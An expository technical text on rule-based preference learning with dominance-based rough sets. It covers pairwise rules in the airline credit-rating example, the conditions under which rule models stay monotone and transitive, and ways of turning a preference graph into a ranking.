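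Some of these labels conflict. United in 1988 did better than USAir in 1992 on nine of the ten criteria but is in a lower class, so the comparison of United with USAir is labelled "no". Japan Airlines is in the same class in 1989 and 1990, so the comparison of its 1990 results with its 1989 results is labelled "yes". But on all ten criteria, United compares more favourably with USAir than Japan Airlines in 1990 does with Japan Airlines in 1989. By the dominance principle, if the Japan Airlines comparison is a "yes", the United comparison should be too.

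The consistency measure ε from VC-DomLEM carries over with pairs in place of alternatives. For a pair labelled "yes", it is

ε(a, b) = number of "no" pairs that dominate (a, b) ÷ number of all "no" pairs

For a pair (a, b) labelled "no", ε is the number of "yes" pairs it dominates, divided by the number of all "yes" pairs. Only one "no" pair, United against USAir, dominates the Japan Airlines pair, so the Japan Airlines pair has an ε of 1/48, or 0.021. The United pair dominates seven "yes" pairs, so its ε is 7/73, or 0.096.

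The airline example uses a threshold of 0.042, which allows two contrary pairs out of 48 or three out of 73. The Japan Airlines pair is therefore in the lower approximation of its label. The United pair is not, so the algorithm no longer has to cover it with a rule, but still uses it as a counterexample when testing rules for "yes".

Szeląg reports that earlier pairwise methods with a threshold of 0 often had small or empty lower approximations. The number of pairs makes this worse. A set of 317 alternatives produces about 100,000 pairs, and each alternative appears in 633 of them, so one wrong class can create hundreds of wrong labels. Each wrong label can exclude many correct ones, as the United pair excludes seven.

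In *Uczenie się preferencji w problemie rankingu z wykorzystaniem dominacyjnej teorii zbiorów przybliżonych*, lecture slides on learning to rank with rough sets, Szeląg (2019) gives the share of pairs kept under the strict definition in 14 data sets. It ranges from 97% for a data set of cars to less than 1% for one with four criteria and nine classes. In the three other data sets with four criteria, the shares are 49%, 34% and 12%. With few criteria, one pair dominates another more easily, so contradictions are more likely.

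### Rules over pairs

In an at-least rule over pairs, the condition for a cardinal criterion is a lower bound on the difference between a's value and b's. For an ordinal criterion, the condition is a lower bound on a's value and an upper bound on b's. Szeląg and colleagues give this example: if car a's maximum speed is at least 25 km/h greater than car b's, a's comfort is at least good and b's comfort is at most medium, then a is at least as good as b. Of the buyer's four pairs, the rule covers only (A, B). It doesn't cover (A, C) because car A, though more comfortable than C, is slower.

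At-most rules reverse all the bounds and conclude that a is not at least as good as b. The example on Szeląg's slides requires that a is at most 20 km/h faster than b, a's comfort is at most medium and b's comfort is at least low. Low is the bottom of that scale, so the last condition always holds. The rule therefore covers any car of medium or low comfort compared with itself, a pair that the table labels "yes". If the compared cars include such a car, the rule can pass only with a threshold above 0. A condition that requires a to be worse than b, for example at least 10 km/h slower, avoids the problem.

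The bounds are values that occur in the table, so a threshold of 25 km/h means that the speeds of some compared pair differ by exactly 25. For the airlines, VC-DomLEM finds five at-least rules and seven at-most rules. The at-least rule with the widest coverage has three conditions:

- a's average benefit margin is at most 1.5 below b's,
- a's benefit margin for the year is at most 11.53 below b's, and
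- a's ratio of shareholder funds to fixed assets for the year is at most 22.6 below b's.

All three bounds come from one comparison, Japan Airlines in 1993 against USAir in 1988. The rule covers 64 of the 73 "yes" pairs and two of the 48 "no" pairs. Its strength is the share of "yes" pairs covered, multiplied by 1 − ε:

64/73 × (1 − 2/48) = 0.840

At the other extreme, one rule has a strength of only 0.014 and rests on a single pair, Metro in 1991 against Metro in 1989. Under this rule, a much shorter debt payback can make up for an average benefit margin up to 8.79 lower. Metro's other results had collapsed between those years, so the pair is a poor basis for a general rule.

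### The preference graph

The next step is to apply the rules to every ordered pair of alternatives, including ones that nobody has compared. The support for "a is at least as good as b" is the strength of the strongest at-least rule that covers the pair, and the support against it is the strength of the strongest at-most rule. The result is a preference graph. Each alternative is a point, and up to two weighted arrows run from a to b, one for each kind of support. Applied to the airlines, the rules produce all four possible combinations:

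| Is the first at least as good as the second? | Support for | Support against |
|---|---|---|
| Delta 1989, Pan Am 1989 | 0.840 | None |
| Pan Am 1989, Delta 1989 | None | 0.679 |
| AMR 1988, Delta 1990 | 0.840 | 0.679 |
| United 1990, "stw" 1991 (presumably Southwest) | None | None |

AMR, the parent company of American Airlines, had higher benefit margins than Delta, so the pair meets the conditions of the strongest at-least rule. But Delta had higher average interest coverage (7.14, compared with 4.93 for AMR), so the pair also meets the conditions of an at-most rule. In the last pair, the second airline is better than United on all ten criteria, but no at-most rule covers the pair. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because both airlines are in the same class, so by class alone United is at least as good.

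Many outranking methods record only the support for a statement, so they treat a lack of support as evidence against it. The graph distinguishes the two, so an analyst can tell whether rules conflict or no rule applies. If rules conflict, the analyst can look up the comparisons behind each rule and ask the person which ones fit the new case better. If no rule applies, the person has probably not compared anything similar, and a few more comparisons would help.

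The arrows can form cycles, so the graph is not yet a ranking. Szeląg and colleagues produce one by adding up each alternative's support for and against, much as in a Borda count. Szeląg also describes two boosted methods by Dembczyński and colleagues that learn from comparisons. PrefRules learns rules about differences between two alternatives and needs the same extra step to produce a ranking. RankRules avoids the graph by learning rules about single alternatives. Each rule raises or lowers an alternative's score, and the scores give the ranking directly.

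### How well the rules rank the airlines

Szeląg and colleagues induced rules from the 11 reference examples twice, once tolerating contradictions and once not, and ranked all 49 alternatives each time. They report agreement with the credit ratings as a correlation between −1 and 1. The table gives this correlation converted to the share of pairs in the wrong order, with ties counting as half an error.

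| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.042 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" pairs in the lower approximation | 64 of 73 | 70 of 73 |
| "No" pairs in the lower approximation | 42 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| At-least rules | 7 | 5 |
| At-most rules | 10 | 7 |
| Errors among the reference examples | 5 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Errors among all 49 alternatives | 17.5% | 9.4% |

The error rates count only pairs from different classes. With tolerance, there are fewer rules and the ranking is better. Two of the three remaining errors among the reference examples involve USAir in 1992, which ranks below United in 1988 and Metro in 1989 despite its higher class.

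The example shows that a dozen short rules, learned from 11 alternatives, can put most of the others in the right order. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would work in practice. The reference examples come from the 33 alternatives whose classes never contradict dominance, and picking those out required the classes of all 49. The calculation also leaves out pairs whose classes contradict dominance, since no ranking that respects dominance could order them correctly. Several airlines appear in both the reference examples and the test set, in different years. Japan Airlines is a reference example in 1989, 1990 and 1993 and a test case in 1991 and 1992, with overlapping five-year averages.

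Another weakness in the case for tolerance is that every contradiction in this table results from treating the ratios as cardinal. Suppose they were ordinal, and a "no" pair (a, b) dominated a "yes" pair (c, d). Then a would dominate c, and d would dominate b. The classes of the reference examples respect dominance, so a's class would be at least as high as c's, and d's at least as high as b's. The "yes" label means that c's class is at least as high as d's, so a's class would be at least as high as b's, and the label of (a, b) could not be "no". The threshold of 0.042 therefore compensates for contradictions that the simplifying assumption created. But if the ratios were treated as ordinal, fewer pairs would dominate one another, and each comparison would support weaker conclusions about new pairs.

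### A test on 14 data sets

Szeląg's slides report a broader test on 14 data sets of up to about 350 alternatives. In each round, the algorithm learned from nine tenths of the alternatives and ranked the remaining tenth. Szeląg compared six variants of the method with SVMrank, a support vector machine that learns a score from comparisons. SVMrank produced no results for three of the data sets.

When only pairs from different classes count, the variant with the best average rank on the other 11 data sets was the one that uses rule strengths and doesn't assume the criteria are complete. Its average rank was 2.55 out of 7, ahead of SVMrank's 3.36. It beat SVMrank on seven data sets and lost on four, but one loss was large, and SVMrank's average correlation is slightly higher, at 0.839 against 0.834. The two are about equally accurate, which favours the rules for anyone who wants to read the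 model.

The same test gives modest support for tolerating contradictions. For this variant, the best threshold was above 0 on 13 of the 14 data sets. But four of the five thresholds tried were above 0, so about 11 would be expected even if the threshold made no difference.

The comparisons in both the airline example and this test come from ordered classes, so they are transitive. Neither shows how well the method handles intransitive direct comparisons.

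## Monotonicity: what secures it and what breaks it

A model made only of at-least rules is monotone if it gives each alternative the highest class that any matching rule concludes, and puts alternatives that match no rule in the lowest class. This holds for every possible alternative, including ones unlike any example. It depends on how the program combines the rules, not on how an algorithm found them or whether they are any good. If the program applies the same rules in a different order, or takes a vote among them, a better student can get a lower class.

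### The basic proof

Suppose x dominates y.

1. Every at-least rule that y matches, x matches too, because y already reaches the rule's lower bounds and x is at least as good on every criterion.
2. So x matches all of y's rules and perhaps some others. The highest conclusion among x's rules is at least as high as the highest among y's.
3. If y matches no rule, it is in the lowest class, and x cannot be below it.

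In each case, x's class is at least as high as y's. The same is true for at-most rules if the model assigns the lowest class among the matching rules' conclusions and defaults to the highest class when no rule matches.

The first step also gives a test for other ways of combining rules. When an alternative improves, it can only gain at-least rules and lose at-most rules. A model is therefore monotone if neither gaining an at-least rule nor losing an at-most rule ever lowers the result.

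Rules over pairs pass the same test, with dominance between pairs replacing ordinary dominance. If a dominates b, then a compares at least as favourably as b with every third alternative. So a has at least as much support in its favour as b and at most as much against it, and a ranking that adds up this support never puts a below b.

### Weighted sums

Boosted models such as MORE start from a constant and add the weights of all the rules that an alternative matches. Kotłowski (2008), in *Statistical Approach to Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, proves that this sum is monotone if at-least rules have non-negative weights and at-most rules have non-positive ones. Improving an alternative can then only add non-negative terms and remove non-positive ones. The constant can have any value because it is the same for every alternative.

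This condition on the signs is sufficient but not necessary, although Dembczyński and colleagues describe it as both. Suppose "mathematics at least good" and "literature at least good" each have a weight of 1, and the rule that requires both has a weight of −1. The sum is 1 for students who are good in at least one subject and 0 for everyone else, so it is monotone despite the negative weight. The sign condition is useful because a reader can check it one rule at a time, without working out how the rules interact.

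MORE's vote between more than two classes is monotone too. Let fₖ be its sum for the question "is this alternative in at least class k?". A positive fₖ adds its absolute value to the vote for class k and every class above it, and a negative fₖ adds its absolute value to the vote for every class below k. Either way, the lead of class k over class k − 1 is fₖ(x). No fₖ falls when x improves, so a higher class's lead over a lower one never decreases, and the winner cannot move down as long as the program always breaks ties in the same direction.

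### First-match lists

Many programs try rules in a fixed order and stop at the first match. Consider this list, with "bad" as the default:

1. If mathematics is at least medium, then the student is medium.
2. If literature is at least medium, then the student is good.

A student with bad mathematics and medium literature fails the first rule's condition but meets the second's, and is classed as good. A student with medium marks in both subjects meets the first rule's condition, so the second rule is never applied and the student is classed as only medium. Raising the mathematics mark therefore lowers the class, even though both rules use only lower bounds.

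Monotonicity fails here because the second rule has a hidden upper bound. In a first-match list, that rule applies only to students the first rule did not match, so its full condition is "literature is at least medium and mathematics is at most bad". Sorting the rules by conclusion, from the highest class to the lowest, removes the problem, because the first matching rule then gives the highest class of all the matching rules.

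With only two classes, the list is monotone whatever the order of its rules, even if it mixes at-least rules for "good" with at-most rules for "bad". Suppose x dominates y and y is good. If y is good because of an at-least rule, x matches that rule too. No earlier at-most rule can match x, because it would also have matched y and made y bad. If y is good by default, it matches no at-most rule, so x matches none either and is also good.

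### Upper bounds and defaults

If a rule has both a lower and an upper bound on the same criterion, an alternative that improves on that criterion can stop matching the rule. For example, if the only rule is "if mathematics is exactly medium, then the student is medium" and the default is "bad", a student who moves from medium to good in mathematics drops from "medium" to "bad".

Each branch of a decision tree is a rule that can set bounds in both directions, so a tree is not necessarily monotone. Checking whether it is requires comparing the leaves in pairs. Whenever the best alternative that fits one leaf dominates the worst that fits another, the first leaf's class must be at least as high as the second's. According to Kotłowski's survey of earlier methods, a 1995 algorithm by Ben-David favours splits that make the tree more nearly monotone but does not guarantee monotonicity. A later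 algorithm by Potharst and Bioch does guarantee it, by adding artificial examples at the best and worst corners of each leaf while the tree grows.

A default class that is too high can break monotonicity. Suppose there are four classes, the default is class 3, and one rule is "if mathematics is at least medium, then the student is at least class 2". A student with bad mathematics matches no rule and gets class 3, while one with medium mathematics gets class 2. The default must be no higher than the lowest class in the conclusion of any at-least rule, unless the program treats the default as a minimum for everyone.

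The Ordinal Learning Model (OLM), an early method from 1989, stores selected examples and gives a new alternative the highest class among the stored examples it dominates, which amounts to one at-least rule per example. If the alternative dominates none of them, OLM uses the class of the nearest one. Kotłowski notes that this fallback can break monotonicity. Suppose marks run from 0 to 10, and OLM has stored a good student with marks of 5 and 5 and a medium student with 9 and 1. A new student with 4 and 4 dominates neither and is nearest to the first, so OLM classes that student as good. A student with 10 and 4 dominates only the second, so OLM classes that student as medium, despite marks at least as high in both subjects.

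### Votes between at-least and at-most rules

At-least and at-most rules together give each alternative a range of classes. The lower end is the highest conclusion of its at-least rules, and the upper end is the lowest conclusion of its at-most rules. Neither end falls when the alternative improves, so the range itself is monotone, but a program that has to name a single class can spoil this. Suppose it uses whichever end the matching rules provide. With four classes, take these two rules:

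- If mathematics is at most medium, then the student is at most class 3.
- If mathematics is at least good, then the student is at least class 2.

A student with medium mathematics gets class 3 and one with good mathematics gets class 2. Their ranges, 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, are in the right order, but the program took the top of the first and the bottom of the second. Always taking the lower end, the upper end or the midpoint would be monotone.

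The 2007 scoring scheme that Szeląg used with VC-DomLEM is not monotone either. It weighs evidence by counting training examples, as Słowiński explains. If none of the matching rules excludes a class, the score of the class is

(examples of the class that the matching rules cover)² ÷ (all examples they cover × all examples of the class)

Suppose the training data are:

| Mathematics | Literature | Verdict | Number of students |
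|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | 4 |
| Medium | Bad | Medium | 10 |
| Bad | Medium | Medium | 1 |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | 5 |

These verdicts respect dominance. Two rules for "at least medium" fit them, one requiring at least medium mathematics and the other at least medium literature. The remaining rules can be "if mathematics is at least good, then good", "if literature is at most medium, then at most medium" and "if both marks are at most bad, then bad".

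A new student has bad mathematics and good literature. Only the literature rule matches, and it covers four good students and one medium student. "Good" scores 4² ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.80 and "medium" scores 1² ÷ (5 × 11) = 0.02, so the student is classified as good. If the mathematics mark rises to medium, the mathematics rule matches as well. Together the two rules cover 4 good and 11 medium students. "Good" now scores 0.27 and "medium" scores 0.73, so the better mark lowers the student's class from "good" to "medium". Taking the highest conclusion of the matching at-least rules would put the student in "medium" both before and after the change.

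The scheme may still predict well on average, because it uses information that the conclusions alone leave out. But anyone who needs a guarantee of monotonicity has to check the voting procedure as well as the rules.

### Constraining the model and relabelling the data

Some methods change the training data instead of the model, so that no example contradicts another through dominance. This does not make the model monotone. Suppose the data contain three students:

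- bad marks in both subjects: bad;
- medium mathematics and bad literature: medium;
- bad mathematics and medium literature: good.

The three verdicts don't contradict each other, and the first-match list above reproduces them all. But the list ranks a student with two medium marks below the third student. Only a constraint on the model can rule out such rankings for unseen cases.

Conversely, a constrained model is monotone even if the data are full of contradictions, though it cannot reproduce them all. Cleaning the data serves other purposes, such as improving accuracy or allowing the use of learners that need consistent examples. *Label Noise Filtering Techniques to Improve Monotonic Classification* (2018) mentions one such learner, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and proposes treating the contradictory examples as noise and removing them before learning. This leaves the other labels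 unchanged but discards data.

Penalties are a weaker alternative to constraints. Kotłowski describes some neural networks that are monotone by construction because their weights are restricted, and others that add a penalty for violations to the training error. A penalty makes violations rarer where the training procedure checks for them, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs.

### A statistical account

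Kotłowski and Słowiński (2009), in *Rule Learning with Monotonicity Constraints*, combine relabelling with a constrained model and explain statistically why both should help. They assume that a better alternative has at least as high a chance of reaching each class. If x dominates x′, then for every class k

P(y ≥ k | x) ≥ P(y ≥ k | x′)

Individual verdicts can still contradict dominance. If a strong student passes with probability 0.8 and a weaker one independently passes with probability 0.6, there is a 12% chance that the weaker one passes and the stronger one fails. Kotłowski's thesis derives the assumption from the simpler idea that x should be at least as likely to land in a higher class than x′ as the other way round, even when neighbouring classes are merged.

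Even under this assumption, the best possible prediction need not be monotone. It depends on how we count errors. The thesis gives an example with three classes, shown here for two students, the stronger of whom has better marks:

| | Bad | Medium | Good | Most probable class | Median class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker student | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Good | Medium |
| Stronger student | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Medium | Medium |

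The stronger student has a better chance of being at least medium and an equal chance of being good, as the assumption requires. But a classifier that maximizes exact hits should predict the most probable class, which puts the stronger student lower. If the penalty is the number of classes by which a prediction misses, the best prediction is the median, which is monotone. Kotłowski and Słowiński state the general result for penalties that depend only on the difference between the true and predicted class and never shrink as the miss grows. The best prediction is always monotone exactly when the penalty is convex, meaning that each further class of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. With two classes, every such penalty meets this condition.

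Their algorithm, LPRules, has three steps.

Like MORE, splitting turns a problem with K classes into K − 1 yes-or-no questions. The predicted class is 1 plus the number of yes answers. It is monotone if the separate answers are, and it is off by at most the number of wrong answers.

For each question, **relabelling** uses a linear program to find the smallest number of labels to change so that no example contradicts another. This restores the original classification for the school director's altered verdicts. The solution is not always unique. In an example from the thesis, one alternative scores 0.6 and 0.5 and is in class 3, while another scores 0.7 and 0.7 and is in class 2. Lowering the first alternative's class or raising the second's removes the contradiction with the same number of changes, so the choice depends on the solver's settings.

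**Learning rules.** A boosting algorithm then builds a weighted vote of at-least and at-most rules that fits the new labels without error. Because such a vote is monotone, it can fit the labels only if they respect dominance. When they do, one rule per example is enough, with "at least as good as this example" for each yes and "at most as good as this example" for each no. The algorithm looks for a vote with few rules and a large margin, which is the smallest amount by which the correct answer wins on any example.

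Fitting every label exactly would normally invite overfitting. Relabelling limits the danger because the ideal classifier is itself monotone, so its answers are one of the labellings that the linear program could have chosen. The program therefore never changes more labels than the ideal classifier would get wrong on the same examples. From this, Kotłowski and Słowiński derive a bound on how much worse LPRules is than the ideal classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in expected error is at most

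M × [2(K − 1) × √(log(2(K − 1)/δ) ÷ n) + √(m ÷ n) × (1/γ₂ + … + 1/γ_K)]

Here n is the number of examples, m is the number of attributes and γₖ is the margin for question k. If the margins stay the same, quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound, but margins tend to shrink as a vote has to fit more examples. M is an unspecified constant, so the formula gives no actual error rate for any data set. The bound also depends on the probabilistic assumption, but the model's monotonicity does not.

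### How accurate the monotone rules are

Kotłowski and Słowiński compared LPRules with four other methods on ten data sets of 119 to 1,728 examples. Two of the methods, OLM and isotonic separation, were designed for monotone problems. Isotonic separation also relabels the data, but then classifies by comparison with stored examples. The other two were a J48 decision tree and a linear support vector machine. These did very poorly when used directly, so the researchers gave them the same series of yes-or-no questions. The table shows how many classes off each method was on average.

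| Data set | OLM | Isotonic separation | LPRules | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Den Bosch | 0.282 | 0.183 | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.202 |
| Employee selection | 0.371 | 0.328 | 0.323 | 0.369 | 0.355 |
| Social workers' decisions | 0.452 | 0.442 | 0.435 | 0.442 | 0.435 |
| Lecturer evaluation | 0.427 | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.415 | 0.444 |
| Job applicants | 1.256 | 1.271 | 1.263 | 1.217 | 1.271 |
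| House prices, Boston | 0.527 | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.332 | 0.314 |
| Computer performance | 0.290 | 0.099 | 0.073 | 0.100 | 0.371 |
| Balance scale | 0.224 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.271 | 0.137 |
| House prices, Windsor | 0.576 | 0.520 | 0.516 | 0.565 | 0.491 |
| Cars | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.078 |

LPRules had the lowest error on eight data sets, including one tie. It needed between 3 and 32 rules per question on average. Kotłowski and Słowiński conclude that respecting monotonicity improves accuracy, but the experiment cannot isolate that effect. LPRules combines many rules, while the decision tree is a single model, and the experiment did not include a rule ensemble without the constraint. Many of the differences in error are also smaller than their standard errors.

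Kotłowski's thesis compares ten algorithms on 12 data sets. LPRules had the best average rank, 3.0, followed by MORE with 4.4. In a conservative statistical test, both significantly outperformed OLM but none of the other algorithms. Naive Bayes, which ignores monotonicity, ranked fifth with 5.2, ahead of an early version of VC-DomLEM with 6.25. In Szeląg's own experiment, VC-DomLEM came first. Each researcher's method did best in that researcher's tests, so there is reason to distrust small differences in either set of results. Kotłowski concludes that ignoring monotonicity reduces accuracy only a little, while ignoring the order of the classes reduces it a lot. The stronger argument for the constraint is that experts may reject even an accurate model if it contradicts what they know.

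### When more is not better

All these proofs require a fixed direction for each criterion, so that either higher or lower values are always better. Room temperature has no such direction, since a room can be too hot or too cold. The usual remedy is to recode the attribute as its distance from the ideal. If the ideal is 21 degrees, a smaller distance from 21 is better, and a model that is monotone in this distance can prefer moderate rooms.

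*Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data* (Minoungou, Mousseau and colleagues, 2021) uses this recoding for single-peaked criteria, where values get worse in both directions from a peak. If someone approves of temperatures from 19 to 23 degrees, the condition becomes "at most 2 degrees from 21". Distance from a single midpoint may not be enough when there are several classes. If 18 to 24 degrees is acceptable and 20 to 23 is comfortable, the midpoints are 21 and 21.5. No threshold on the distance from 21 can separate 23 degrees, which is comfortable, from 19, which is not, because both are 2 degrees away. Minoungou and colleagues give each class its own midpoint. Another solution is to have the person rank the temperatures and use the ranks as the criterion. Neither solution works if the ideal depends on another attribute, as when someone wants a warm bathroom but a cool bedroom, unless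 the two attributes are merged into one.

If nobody knows the direction, Słowiński suggests including the attribute twice, once with higher values as better and once with lower values as better. A rule can then select an interval by combining a lower bound on one copy with an upper bound on the other. In *Inductive discovery of laws using monotonic rules*, Błaszczyński, Greco and Słowiński (2012) transform the data to find relationships that hold only in some parts of the range, and report predictions about as good as those of the best classifiers. Including an attribute twice weakens the monotonicity guarantee. If temperature is included twice, one room dominates another only if it is at least as warm and at least as cool, so the two must have the same temperature. Monotonicity therefore no longer restricts how the model treats a change in temperature.

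Minoungou and colleagues instead use an algorithm to set the direction. For each uncertain criterion, it determines whether higher values are better, lower values are better, or the best values lie in the middle or at the two ends. At the same time, it fits the weights and thresholds of a weighted majority rule like the one in ELECTRE TRI.

In simulations, the algorithm learned from 200 examples generated by a known model. It classified about 93% of new cases correctly but was much worse at finding the directions of the criteria. With nine criteria, it identified the right type 55% of the time when one criterion was uncertain and 35% when four were, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures include only the runs that finished within an hour, 28 out of 100 in the hardest setting. The type was hardest to identify for criteria with little weight, with a success rate of 44%. Such criteria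 rarely change a verdict, so a model can predict well even when it has their directions reversed.

This happened with real data on 898 patients whom anaesthesiologists had classified by their fitness for surgery. Blood glucose should have been single-peaked, because both very high and very low levels are dangerous. The algorithm reproduced 99.4% of the classifications but learned that lower glucose is always at least as good. The model is monotone in that direction, so it would never put a patient in a worse class for having too little glucose. The data did not support a penalty for low glucose, since some patients with low levels were in the better class and some with normal levels were in the worse one.

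The algorithm found the expected peak, with approved values from 0.93 to 1.18 grams per litre, only after Minoungou and colleagues removed both of these groups, a total of 274 patients. This confirms that it can detect a peak when the data clearly contain one. But choosing which patients to remove required already knowing which glucose levels are normal, and an analyst who knew this could have recoded the criterion from the start.

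## Transitivity: what secures it and what breaks it

A model that gives each alternative a score or class is transitive whatever its rules look like. Rules that compare alternatives in pairs may not be transitive, even if every rule is monotone. A program can still derive a ranking from such rules by resolving any cycles, but the ranking then overrides some of the rules. Whether that is a loss depends partly on whether people's preferences are transitive, which researchers have disputed since the 1950s.

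### Scores

If g(a) ≥ g(b) and g(b) ≥ g(c), then g(a) ≥ g(c), no matter how the program computes g. The first-match list that put a student in a lower class for a better mathematics mark isn't monotone, but it is transitive because it puts every student in exactly one class.

The guarantee holds only if the program compares the scores directly. Suppose it ignores differences of up to 5 points, so that a is at least as good as b whenever g(a) ≥ g(b) − 5. Then an alternative scoring 0 is at least as good as one scoring 4, and the one scoring 4 is at least as good as one scoring 8, but the one scoring 0 is not at least as good as the one scoring 8. Only strict preference remains transitive, because two leads of more than 5 points add up to more than 10.

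### Monotone rules that form a cycle

The majority comparison on three criteria, which has one at-least rule for each pair of criteria, can produce a cycle. Consider these alternatives, with higher values better:

| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

x beats y on criteria 1 and 3, y beats z on criteria 1 and 2, and z beats x on criteria 2 and 3. No rule covers any of these pairs in the opposite order, so the preferences form a strict cycle. The rules are monotone all the same. Improving x can only help it against y and z, and an alternative that dominates another always beats or ties with it.

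A single rule on a single criterion can also be intransitive. Under the rule "if a's value minus b's value is at least −1, then a is at least as good as b", a value of 0 is at least as good as 1, and 1 is at least as good as 2. But the rule doesn't make 0 at least as good as 2, because the two differences of −1 add up to −2.

### When one rule is transitive

The problem disappears if no threshold is negative. Take a rule that requires gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(b) ≥ tᵢ on each of its criteria, with every tᵢ ≥ 0, and suppose it covers both (a, b) and (b, c). On each criterion,

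gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(c) = [gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(b)] + [gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(c)] ≥ 2tᵢ ≥ tᵢ

The rule therefore covers (a, c) too. With a negative threshold the last step fails, because 2tᵢ is then less than tᵢ.

Conditions on ordinal criteria can't break transitivity, whatever their limits. They set a lower limit on the first alternative and an upper limit on the second. If a rule covers (a, b) and (b, c), then a meets the lower limits and c meets the upper limits, so (a, c) meets both. The earlier rule about cars is therefore transitive, since its only difference threshold is a speed advantage of 25 km/h.

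An alternative differs from itself by zero, so a rule on differences is reflexive only if none of its thresholds is positive. Any negative threshold, which tolerates a small deficit, makes the rule intransitive as soon as three suitably spaced alternatives exist. A single rule that must be both reflexive and transitive therefore needs all its thresholds to be exactly 0, so it covers a pair (a, b) only when a is at least as good as b on every listed criterion.

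Among the airline rules, the at-least rule with the widest coverage is not transitive. It allows a's average benefit margin to be up to 1.5 below b's. For three otherwise identical airlines with margins of 0, 1 and 2, the rule covers the first against the second and the second against the third, but not the first against the third. The algorithm learned this rule from credit classes, which are transitive, so transitive training data don't guarantee transitive rules.

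### Why several transitive rules can fail together

Each of the three majority rules has thresholds of 0 and is transitive on its own. Together they are not transitive, because a chain can use one rule for its first step and another for its second. The rule for criteria 1 and 3 puts x above y, and the rule for criteria 1 and 2 puts y above z. These two steps guarantee only that x is at least as good as z on criterion 1, which isn't enough to satisfy any of the rules.

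An analyst can check a set of difference rules for transitivity by taking every pair of rules, including each rule paired with itself, and adding their thresholds on each criterion they share. A pair passes if some rule in the set uses only those shared criteria and has thresholds no higher than the sums. When the pair implies that a is preferred to b and b to c, that rule implies that a is preferred to c. If every pair passes, the set is transitive.

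A lexicographic comparison of price and quality is transitive under two rules. The first requires a to be at least one euro cheaper than b, and the second requires a to be at least as good as b on both criteria. If a chain of comparisons uses the first rule at least once, its first item is at least one euro cheaper than its last, so the first rule also holds between those two. If the chain uses only the second rule, its first item is at least as good as its last on both criteria, so the second rule holds between them.

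Majority rules fail the check, and so does every set of rules of the same kind that doesn't reduce to one rule. Suppose each rule requires a to be at least as good as b on some group of criteria, and every combination of at least three levels per criterion can occur. For any two groups A and B, there are then alternatives a, b and c such that A's rule covers (a, b), B's rule covers (b, c), and a is at least as good as c only on the criteria that A and B share. Transitivity therefore requires a rule whose group lies inside the overlap. If O is the smallest group in the set, its overlap with any other group must contain a group from the set. That group lies inside O and can't be smaller than O, so it must be O. Every other group therefore includes all of O, and the rule for O already covers every pair the other rules cover.

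Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives*, prove a related result for strict preferences that depend only on which criteria favour each alternative. If such a preference is transitive and every criterion has at least three ranked levels, a set of criteria forms an oligarchy. An alternative that is better on every criterion in the oligarchy wins, and one that is better on any of them cannot lose. In a lexicographic comparison, the oligarchy is the most important criterion alone. If a win requires unanimity, the oligarchy includes every criterion, and most pairs remain undecided. Majority voting, which shares power among the criteria, can produce cycles.

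Preferences can still cycle when a model weighs the size of the differences. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) restates Amos Tversky's theorem about the additive difference model, which rescales the difference on each attribute and adds up the results. With three or more attributes, the model is transitive only if every rescaling function is linear. The total is then one alternative's weighted score minus the other's, so the pairwise model is a scoring model. With two attributes, the functions may be curved, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of unit. The tenant violated this condition by cubing differences in rent but not in floor area. Cubing both would have removed the cycle.

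### From a preference graph to a ranking

A designer could also let the model learn transitivity from data. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) note in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that a model that takes two alternatives as input can do this but needs a large amount of data. Even then, its preferences among new alternatives may form a cycle. The usual solution is to accept the pairwise outputs as they are and compute a ranking from them.

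Szeląg and colleagues begin by combining the support for and against each comparison into one number:

R(a, b) = [support for + 1 − support against] ÷ 2

R is 0.92 for Delta against Pan Am in 1989, where support is 0.840 for and none against. It is 0.58 for AMR in 1988 against Delta in 1990, where the rules conflict, and 0.5 when no rule applies. This conversion hides the graph's distinction between conflicting rules and missing ones.

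They then compare five ways of ranking the alternatives:

- **Net flow** adds up R(a, b) − R(b, a) over all the other alternatives b and ranks by the total.
- **Repeated net flow** uses these totals only to pick the best alternative, removes it, recalculates the totals for the rest and continues.
- **Weakest comparison** ranks each alternative by its lowest R(a, b).
- **Repeated weakest comparison** does the same, removing the best alternative each time.
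- **Two flows** makes one ranking from the sums of R(a, b) and another from the sums of R(b, a), and leaves two alternatives incomparable if the rankings disagree about them.

The table gives the ten properties that Szeląg and colleagues consider desirable, in their order of priority.

| Property | Requirement | Methods that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Names and listing order have no effect | None |
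| Monotonicity | Better comparisons never lower an alternative's position | Both repeated methods |
| Covering compatibility | An alternative that compares at least as well as another in every respect never ranks below it | None |
| Independence of non-discriminating alternatives | Alternatives that compare identically with all the rest do not affect the order of the rest | Both weakest-comparison methods |
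| Independence of circuits | Adding the same amount to every step of a cycle changes nothing | All except net flow |
| Ordinality | Only the order of the R values matters, not their size | Net flow, repeated net flow, two flows |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in R do not cause radical changes in the ranking | Both repeated methods |
| Faithfulness | If R is already a complete ranking, it stays as it is | Weakest comparison |
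| Data preservation | If R is transitive and contains only zeros and ones, the ranking keeps all its comparisons | None |
| Greatest faithfulness | If some alternatives are at least as good as all others, the top place goes to one of them | Net flow, repeated net flow |

The net flow and two flows methods each have eight of the ten properties. Szeląg and colleagues choose net flow because it has the first five, a choice that depends on ranking independence of circuits above greatest faithfulness. An analyst who reversed that order would choose two flows, which leaves some pairs unranked.

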